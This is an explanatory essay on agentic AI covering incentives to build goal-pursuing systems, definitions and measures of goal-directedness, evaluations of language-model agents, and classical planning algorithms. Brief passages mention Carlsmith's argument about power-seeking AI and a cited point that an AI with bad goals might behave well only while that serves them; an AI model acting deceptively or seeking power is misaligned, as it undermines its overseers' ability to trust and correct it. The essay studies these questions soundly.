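# Agentic AI: whether computers can plan and pursue goals, and whether economic incentives favour building systems that do

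## The two claims and the background they need

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues goals. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. Its goal is the outcome, or the measure of outcomes, that determines which actions it chooses. A program that translates a letter is useful without being an agent. A program told to win back a lost customer comes much closer if it writes to the customer, reads the reply and then tries something else, though definitions of goal pursuit differ on where to draw the line.

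Two claims lie behind the expectation that companies will build machines that plan and pursue goals, and give them serious work. The possibility claim is that nothing in principle prevents a machine from pursuing goals, because planning and optimisation are cognitive processes that a computer can carry out. Planning means using a model of the world to compare possible courses of action by their consequences before acting. Optimisation means searching a set of options for one that scores high on a given measure. The incentive claim is that a good deal of valuable work consists of pursuing goals, with the chief executive's job as the standard example, and that automating this work is valuable enough that firms will build machines to do it.

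*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a paper on the dangers of advanced AI, says that economic incentives favour systems that pursue objectives on their own over systems that need a person to direct every decision, and calls those incentives "inexorable". The incentive claim doesn't need to be that strong. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite developers' announcements, which are easier to check. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divides AI development into five stages. At the third, systems spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf, and at the fifth they function as whole organisations. A published plan like this is decent evidence that a developer wants to build such systems, but poor evidence that it can.

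### From possible to built

A strong motive does not make something feasible. People have wanted a cheap way to turn lead into gold since the time of the alchemists. Physicists have done it in particle accelerators, but running the accelerator costs vastly more than the gold is worth. Feasibility does not guarantee a market either. Air France and British Airways flew passengers across the Atlantic faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, then retired Concorde, and no airline has replaced it.

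Possibility, feasibility and likelihood are separate questions. A machine is possible in principle if no law of nature or mathematics rules it out. It is feasible at a reasonable cost if somebody could build it with the money, hardware, data and know-how available. It is likely to be built if the people who could build it have enough reason to, and law, customers and their own caution do not stop them. The possibility claim answers the first question, and the incentive claim bears on the third. Neither claim settles whether a machine is feasible at a reasonable cost, which is an engineering question.

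In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took as his first premise that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build AI systems that make and execute plans, outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or business strategy, and accurately understand what gaining power would do for them. His second premise, which is conditional on the first, is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. He gave the first premise a probability of about 65%. His remaining doubt must have been almost entirely about whether systems could reach that level of ability and breadth of understanding at a feasible cost, since he already counted AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a planner in his sense.

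Leaving aside machines that somebody builds without much reason to, the chance of ending up with goal-directed AI of a given kind is a product:

P(built) = P(feasible) × P(strong incentive, given feasible) × P(built, given both)

Using Carlsmith's 65% for the first factor and an illustrative 80% for each of the others, the product is about 42%. Readers who set the first factor at 100% can still get a low product if they think that cheap, specialised programs will do most of the work, or that firms will judge the risks too high.

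Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly, including for features that buyers don't specifically want. In his example, people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, so there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would be as happy with a fireproof one. Similarly, a firm may only want its stock ordered on time, but the cheapest system that does this reliably may be one that plans and pursues goals.

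### The "CEO AI" question

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to Gates's project page, *Interviews*, 92 were chosen at random from researchers who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five were recommended by others. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) reports that an early batch of eleven interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and that the interviewees were paid.

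In one transcript, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, Gates describes a system with the cognitive capacities to replace all present-day jobs, "whether or not we choose to have those jobs replaced". He then summarises a decade of progress and the money and talent flowing into the field, before asking the central question of whether anybody will ever build systems of such generality, such as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", and how soon. Gates is asking about feasibility and explicitly sets aside whether people would choose to have the jobs replaced.

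Three quarters of the researchers said at some point in the conversation that humanity would get there eventually. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range. The shares overlap because several people endorsed more than one date. Another 22% of the researchers thought it would never happen, most often because they could not see current progress in AI leading to it.

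That reason is weaker than the word "never" suggests. It concerns what is feasible with the methods of 2022, so a person could hold it and still fully accept the possibility claim. The researcher in the March transcript, a computational neuroscientist, expressed different kinds of doubt. The researcher put general AI at "50 plus years" away and warned that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", meaning that fast growth now may still be followed by a plateau soon. The same person liked the idea of creating general AI but would not want to see a CEO AI, which is an objection to building one and leaves open whether anybody could.

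The percentages deserve only moderate weight. Gates wrote that the response rate was generally very low, which biased the sample towards friendly people. Gates also found that most interviewees from the conference sample had not thought much about the future beyond 50 years, so many of the dates were probably made up on the spot.

AI systems have improved a lot since 2022, when Gates used GPT-3 as his example of an impressive system. GPT-3 could do some text generation, translation, coding and mathematics. Four years later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a human expert around 12 hours, with a wide margin of error (5 to 66 hours). By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving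 rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

### Objectives, networks and language models

An algorithm is a procedure, such as long division, that fixes every step exactly enough for a machine to follow. An objective is a rule that scores each option so that an algorithm can rank them and pick the best. Suppose six people need a meeting room, and the free rooms have 4, 8 and 20 seats. A simple objective rules out any room with fewer than six seats and scores the others −1 for each empty seat. The room for 8 scores −2 and the room for 20 scores −14, so a program that searches for the highest score, which is called optimisation, picks the room for 8.

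The objective was easy to write down in that case, but it is not easy for a company. To make this point, Gates returned to the example of the chief executive and asked interviewees to imagine telling a CEO AI to maximise profits while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* replied that somebody still has to state the objective clearly, however good the optimisation is, and doubted that a society or even a single corporation could agree on one.

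Most current AI rests on neural networks, which are algorithms whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody writes the rules of such a system by hand. Developers show it examples, and whenever its output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In a network for images, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces. Training is therefore itself an optimisation, in which the options are settings of the weights and the measure is the error.

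A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software draws one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. During training, the usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Reducing this penalty over an enormous body of text forces the network's weights to capture a great deal about what the text describes.

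Training on prediction alone yields a system that continues a text plausibly. Reinforcement learning adds training in which the model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker supplies the score, for instance by testing whether code runs correctly. The second form matters more for agents because it rewards getting a result, however the model reached it.

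A trained system's goal cannot be inferred from the reward alone. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward to an employment contract, which can never cover every case, and conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

### One turn of a language-model agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. To act, it needs other software around it, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness. In a language-model agent, this software runs the model in a loop, with tools and memory, so that the system acts, receives the result and acts again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The same loop can handle an office errand, such as booking a room for six people on Thursday afternoon.

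1. The harness assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will receive. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (here, one that searches the room calendar and one that makes bookings), some facts about the setting such as today's date, and finally the user's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The output can be either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. In this case it is a request to search for rooms with at least six seats on Thursday after noon.
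3. The harness runs the search. The model never touches the calendar: it produces text that names a tool and the settings for it, and ordinary software does the rest. The search finds a room for 8, free at two o'clock, and a room for 20, free all afternoon.
4. The harness adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The new output is a request to book the room for 8.
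5. The booking fails, because a colleague took the room a moment earlier. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the model's next output is a request to book the room for 20. This time the calendar returns a confirmation.
6. The harness queries the model once more. The output is now a short message telling the user which room to go to, with no further request for a tool, so the loop stops and control returns to the user.

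When the booking failed in the fifth step, the error entered the prompt and the model's output changed accordingly, though nobody had written a rule for that case. Longer jobs need more explicit planning, and Codex includes a tool that lets the model write down a plan and revise it as it works.

Memory in this design is mostly the prompt. The model keeps nothing from one query to the next, so Codex sends the whole history every time. If each step adds k tokens, n steps send k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 500 tokens a step, ten steps send 27,500 tokens and a hundred steps send about 2.5 million. According to Bolin, OpenAI limits the computation this requires by starting each new prompt with an exact copy of the old one. The servers can then reuse earlier computation, so the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square.

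A harder limit is the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one query. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex deals with this by compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter stand-in. In an early version, the stand-in was a written summary, so any detail it left out was missing from every later step. This is one reason why an agent's ability to do a task depends so much on the task's horizon, meaning how far ahead in time or steps the agent must plan and stay on course. Horizons range from three tool calls for booking a room to years for running a company.

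The harness also determines how much the system does without asking. Codex prompts include instructions on when to request the user's permission before running a command. If the harness in the example paused before every tool call until the user approved it, there would be a human in the loop. If the developer removed the booking tool, the same model could still report that a room was free at two, but the user would have to book it. A system that only informs or advises is known as tool AI. The model has the same ability in all these versions, but its autonomy varies. A developer can change that autonomy with a few lines of ordinary code, so a firm that already pays for a capable adviser needs little extra engineering to let it act.

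## What counts as pursuing a goal

When the agent in the booking example lost one room and requested another, it was natural to say it was trying to get a room. People also say that water tries to find its way downhill, but they don't mean it literally. Whether "trying" is any more literal for the agent than for water depends on what pursuing a goal requires. Daniel Dennett, Joseph Carlsmith and two overlapping groups of computer scientists have each offered an account. The accounts mostly agree about people but disagree about thermostats, trained game players and language models.

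### Prediction, planning and adaptation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if treating it as a rational being with goals and beliefs predicts its behaviour reliably, and no other way of predicting it works as well. He called treating a system this way the intentional stance. His standard example was a chess computer. In principle, an opponent could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but either would take far too long during a game. It is much easier to assume that the machine wants to win, knows the position and will play the best move it can find.

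That makes having a goal partly a matter of interpretation. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett contrasted two views of what it is to have a belief. For a realist, whether somebody has a certain belief is like whether they have a certain virus. It is an objective fact about their internal state, and an observer can only make good guesses about it. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether they have style or talent. Dennett wanted to combine the two views, holding that the patterns in behaviour are real but that only somebody who adopts the intentional stance can pick them out.

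Carlsmith needed a narrower notion, "agentic planning", for his argument about AI systems that seek power. A system does agentic planning when it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. His typical example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

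Carlsmith doesn't require a system to literally contain a model and a list of criteria, since people dispute whether even humans work that way. The system only has to do something "close enough" to justify the same predictions. This brings him nearer to Dennett than his definition suggests, though he requires a system to resemble a more demanding pattern than Dennett does. The objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or constant, and a system may plan in some circumstances and not in others. He also says that "muddyness about abstractions" in this area is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

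*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

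The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it sets off to the left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, which makes left the better choice, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Whether the mouse switches to the left shows whether it was going right because of the cheese. The experiment rules out lucky accidents, which is hard to do by only watching a system's normal behaviour.

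### A score for goal-directedness

Dennett's idea invites measurement, because prediction is something one can score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a quantity they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random:

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

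The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, s is what the system observes, d is the option it takes and n is the number of options it has. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Each π′ is a prediction that follows from the goal and assigns a probability to every option. The term log π′(d | s) is high when the prediction gave a high probability to the option the system took, and log(1/n) is the score of a random guess.

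Knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict its behaviour, because the system may be good or bad at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take, for each level of success the system could reach, the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes as little as possible about the system beyond its goal and its competence. When there is only one decision, these policies give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected value for the goal and β represents competence. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain.

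In a simple example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

1. The prediction that fits best is the one that also gives 80% to the cheese. This requires exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, so β = log 2, or about 0.69.
2. The average score of that prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is about −0.50.
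3. A coin toss scores log 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that runs to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and so does one that runs away from it 80% of the time. The score reflects how much the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, and MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for avoidance.

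The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. In a game with 40 moves and 30 options at each, it is 40 × log 30, or about 136. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as an amount of evidence, so it is lower for an easy goal, which a system might reach without aiming at it. In one experiment, they worked out the best possible policies for a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal area next to a cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only between 16.8 and 21.4 when they enlarged the goal to two, three or four squares.

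### Seven hard cases

The table applies the accounts to seven systems. Some of the verdicts are the authors' own, and the others follow from their definitions.

| System | Dennett | Carlsmith | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling downhill | No | No | No | Top score for one decision |
| Thermostat | Barely | No | Only together with its designers | Top score for each decision |
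| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has the new rules | High |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | The training process, but not the trained player | High |
| Language model writing a business plan | Yes, but the goal is a good text | No | Depends on the experiment | Zero for profit if nobody uses the plan |
| Language-model agent carrying out the plan | Yes, if it is reliable | Yes, if it chooses by expected results | Yes, if it responds to news | Measurable in a simulation |
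| Corporation | Yes | Yes, but he files it under "human" | Yes | Hardly measurable |

The ball is a harder case than the rock in the pipe, because tilting the slope the other way does change which way it rolls. But its policy stays fixed, since it always goes wherever the ground under it falls away. A ball in a shallow dip stays there even if there is a deep valley beyond the rim, so it isn't adapting to where its movements lead. The MEG formula doesn't account for this. Suppose the slope runs down to the left or to the right with equal probability, and we count the ball's direction as its decision. The goal of being lower then predicts the ball's direction perfectly, and the ball scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. It scores this high because the formula compares the goal with a coin toss. Dennett would compare it with physics, which predicts the direction just as well and also predicts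 the speed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing systems under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

*Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, reports that Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance even to thermostats. Carlsmith rules thermostats out because they do nothing close enough to planning with a model of the world. Kenton and colleagues imagine somebody altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat is an agent only when combined with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues think this is typical of simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

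The same reasoning has an awkward result for MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves. Carlsmith gives it as a clear example of an agentic planner, but it stops learning when training ends. If somebody changed the rules afterwards, it would keep planning by the old ones. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy of this kind is generally not an agent, though the training process is. An ordinary chess engine has a better claim to be one, because its rules are written in a separate part of the program, which a programmer can edit to change its moves at once. So of two programs that play equally good chess, one can count as an agent and the other not. The difference hardly matters while the rules of chess stay the same, but it would matter a great deal in a business, where the rules change all the time.

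Whether a language model that writes a business plan on request counts as pursuing a goal depends on which goal one has in mind. We can predict the text quite well by assuming that the model aims to write a convincing plan. The prediction improves little if we also assume that it aims to make the business profitable, since the model stops when the text is finished. Carlsmith says that a system that merely generates plans doesn't qualify unless it generates them to select outputs that promote its own objectives. He leaves open whether a model might do something like planning while it composes the text.

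To test whether a model that writes a plan is aiming at profit, researchers could run an experiment in the style of Kenton and colleagues and tell the model that the reader will do the opposite of whatever the plan recommends. A model aiming at profit should then recommend the worst ideas it can think of. If it writes an ordinary plan, it was only aiming at a text that looks like a plan. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for profit is zero if nobody acts on the text, because a system cannot score on an outcome that it doesn't affect. Scoring the model on the text itself would be pointless, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, because any system that always gives the same output to the same input looks perfectly directed at producing that output.

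When the same model instead runs in a loop and carries out the plan, it can read about a supplier's refusal, or new information about how the world works, in plain language, as a person would. Kenton and colleagues' remark about trained policies therefore fits such an agent badly, because its behaviour depends on what it reads, even though its weights are as fixed as MuZero's. Experiments are needed to show whether it really adapts, and how reliably.

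The accounts can also apply to corporations. Kenton and colleagues use a firm as their first example of an agent, and Carlsmith counts corporations as agent-like systems made up largely of human agents. MEG is hard to apply to a corporation in practice, because computing it means trying out other policies in the same environment, and nobody can rerun an economy to see what would happen if a firm had a different pricing department.

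### Intelligence, consciousness, autonomy and chosen goals

A corporation pursues profit without being a person, which suggests that pursuing a goal requires less than people tend to read into it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, take agency apart in a way that helps here. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan. They describe an agent by a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

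- representing the environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it
- having goals and directing its resources at them
- forming expectations about how valuable each behaviour would be
- deciding between behaviours
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring its own progress
- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
- autonomy, which is doing all of this without outside control

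Chai and Railton's low-profile examples are the larva of a sponge and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when there is enough dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to being an agent. A grain of sand in a current may trace the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information or energy of its own to get there.

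The larva pursues goals with next to no intelligence, and a system can also be highly capable without pursuing goals. Greater ability helps a system reach the goals it has but doesn't give it new ones. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, a task that used to take skilled people a great deal of work. Chai and Railton note that researchers don't usually consider such systems agents, since they take no actions beyond their predictions.

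Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences such as pain or pleasure. They consider it an open question whether machines would need consciousness or emotion to solve problems as generally as people do. If so, an unconscious agent would be limited in how capable it could become, but it could still pursue goals. The law already treats corporations as agents that can break rules and respond to penalties, without assuming that a corporation has a unified mind.

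Autonomy is also separate from goal pursuit. A booking agent that must wait for approval before every tool call has very little autonomy, but it may try to book a room just as persistently as one that acts freely. A system can also be strongly directed at a goal that somebody else gave it. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, as when a passenger gives a driverless car a destination and the car chooses the route and the many smaller steps. A taxi driver likewise tries to reach a destination that the passenger chose. People and other animals do, however, revise even their final goals, and Chai and Railton think that this makes them more flexible.

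### Tests on language models

Ability and goal-directedness are easy to confuse in an experiment, because a system that fails may be unable to do the task or may not be putting its abilities to use. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

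GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. A model would reach 17 cm if it used all its skills, but it builds a tower of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness (GD) is therefore (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A low-skilled model can still score 1 if it uses all the skills it has.

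The experiments used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block that is 0.9 cm, and averaging nine readings reduces it to 0.3 cm. There were four main tasks. In the first, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower. In the second, it had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The third added building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would fail and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would appear as a distraction. The fourth combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

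Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each setting. To find out what a model could do, they gave it the parts of each task separately, such as measuring one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how well it would have done on the whole task with those skills.

Most models fell short of what they could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, added "for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers.

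Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability. Long prompts were not the main cause of this shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when they went through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

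This evidence is limited. Everitt and colleagues used only one toy environment and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. They also measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its prompt. If its developers trained it to keep its answers short, a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal well. The eight models are also now old. Claude Opus 4.6 could hardly have completed long software tasks in 2026 if it had left its abilities unused, so the gap is probably smaller today, though the 2025 scores can't show by how much.

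Everitt and colleagues looked only at behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that this isn't enough, so they also examined the model's internal representations. A system with bad goals might behave well for as long as that served those goals, and a system that makes a wrong move may be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings. They also cite Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who argue that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or when several agents interact.

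The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. It had to find its way to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. It was 100% in empty grids and 67% in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the goal was guiding the moves.

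The results with keys were less clear-cut. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having, so something like a habit was competing in a small way with the goal in the prompt.

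Arghal and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The best type of probe got around 70% of squares right, and on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against the map decoded by the probes. On average, 58% of these moves were right on that map. Some would have been right by luck, since more than one move is often optimal, but the result fits a system that heads for its goal using an inaccurate map.

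Arghal and colleagues used another probe to predict the model's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned about its position, the probe identified the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, though it is weak beyond the first few steps, and it is only correlational. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity at the positions where the probes had read the map, its moves changed only if they altered all the layers at once, not one at a time. Carlsmith's definition requires plans made on the basis of a model of the world. GPT-OSS-20B has something like a model of the world and something like a plan, but nobody has yet shown that the plan is based on the model.

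### The sense that the two claims need

A modest definition of goal pursuit is enough for both the possibility claim and the incentive claim, even if it leaves some hard cases unsettled. A system pursues a goal if the goal best explains and predicts what it does, and if its behaviour changes when another action would serve the goal better. The first condition comes from Dennett and the second from Kenton and colleagues. Planning, in Carlsmith's sense, is the most powerful way to meet both, because a system that compares the likely results of its actions can adapt to circumstances it has never met.

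The ball fails this test. The thermostat passes within a very narrow range, because it stops heating when the room is warm but fails as soon as somebody alters the heater. A chess engine passes only within chess. A language model that only writes a business plan is pursuing the goal of writing a good text, while one that carries out the plan is pursuing the plan's goal to the extent that it copes when things go wrong. The useful question is therefore how wide a range of changes a machine can adapt to while still pursuing the same outcome.

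The possibility claim requires only that nothing in principle stops a computer from moving up this scale. The incentive claim is about the upper part of the scale, because anyone running a company has to keep going through lost customers, new laws and failed suppliers. Neither claim requires a machine to be conscious, to choose its own final goals or to act without supervision. John Searle and some biologists deny that machines can have real goals. Even if they are right, a firm can still build and sell a machine that adapts in this way, and the firm's competitors would have to deal with what the machine does.

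## How computers plan, from search programs to language models

Computers have been able to plan since the 1950s, but somebody first has to state the problem exactly. The standard statement is known as a Markov decision process and has five parts:

- States are the situations that can arise. A state includes everything that matters for what happens next.
- Actions are the options open to the planner in each state.
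- Transitions give the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. They are the planner's world model, meaning whatever lets it predict what would follow from an action.
- Rewards are what the planner gains or loses by taking an action in a state.
- The horizon is the number of steps over which the rewards count.

Suppose a shop has three periods left on its lease. In each period it either sells, earning its current rate, or advertises, which costs $10 and raises the rate by $25 from then on. The rate starts at $20. The state is the current rate, and the transitions are certain. Selling in all three periods earns $60. Advertising first and then selling twice earns −10 + 45 + 45 = $80.

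In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to find the best plan without listing every plan. Let V(k, s) be the most that the planner can expect to earn from state s with k periods left. With no periods left, V is zero. Otherwise

V(k, s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(k − 1, s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the states s′ that could come next. The Bellman equation scores each action by its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Since V with three periods left depends on V with two left, the calculation starts at the end and works backwards.

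1. With one period left, selling earns the current rate and advertising loses $10. Selling is better, so V(1, 20) = 20, V(1, 45) = 45 and V(1, 70) = 70.
2. With two periods left and a rate of $20, selling gives 20 + 20 = 40 and advertising gives −10 + 45 = 35, so V(2, 20) = 40. At a rate of $45, selling gives 45 + 45 = 90 and advertising gives −10 + 70 = 60, so V(2, 45) = 90.
3. With three periods left and a rate of $20, selling gives 20 + 40 = 60 and advertising gives −10 + 90 = 80. The best plan is to advertise now and then sell twice.

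A shop that always takes the best immediate payoff sells in every period, because selling earns $20 right away while advertising loses $10, and it ends up with $60. A planner that looks two periods ahead also sells, because selling earns $40 over that time and advertising only $35. Only a planner that looks ahead to the end of the lease will advertise.

The same equation also works when outcomes are uncertain. If the advertisement works with probability p and otherwise leaves the rate at $20, advertising first is worth −10 + 90p + 40(1 − p) = 30 + 50p. That is more than $60 only if p is above 0.6, so the shop needs a decent estimate of p to plan well.

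Working backwards also saves a lot of computation. Over 30 periods the shop has more than a billion possible plans, but its rate depends only on how many times it has advertised, so the method covers just 465 combinations of period and rate. The saving disappears when the program has to track more things. A shop with 20 products and ten possible stock levels for each has 10²⁰ states. Bellman called this problem the curse of dimensionality, and it is why most planning programs examine only a small part of what could happen.

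### Deciding where to search

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote an early program of this kind, the General Problem Solver, in the late 1950s. It used means-ends analysis, which works from the goal:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick an important difference.
2. Look up an action that reduces differences of that type.
3. If the action isn't possible yet, make its missing condition a new goal and go back to the first step.

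Newell and Simon illustrated means-ends analysis with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, so the parent's next goal is to get one, which means telephoning a repair shop. The General Problem Solver proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, but people had to write a table matching actions to differences for each type of problem. The method also struggles when the way to a goal first leads away from it, as when a shop must lose $10 to earn more later.

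Later planning programs kept the idea of actions with conditions and effects. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris that has to deliver a package to London. The "drive" action requires a road between two cities and changes the truck's location. One plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Programs called classical planners search for such sequences, first exploring the states that seem closest to the goal. They often estimate that distance by solving an easier version of the problem, in which no action undoes what another has achieved.

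AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns its own estimates by playing chess, Go or shogi against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, indicating how promising the move seems, and a prediction of who will win. A search then builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

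Q(a) is the average prediction for the positions that the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from the position, N(a) is the number of times it has tried move a, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried two moves 16 times in total. The first has an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 12 tries, so it scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.68. The second has an average of 0.4, a probability of 0.4 and 4 tries, so it scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.72. The search tries the second move next, even though it seems worse so far, because it has tried that move less often.

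After many such passes, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search results and its predictions closer to the game results. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but made up for this by choosing better which positions to examine.

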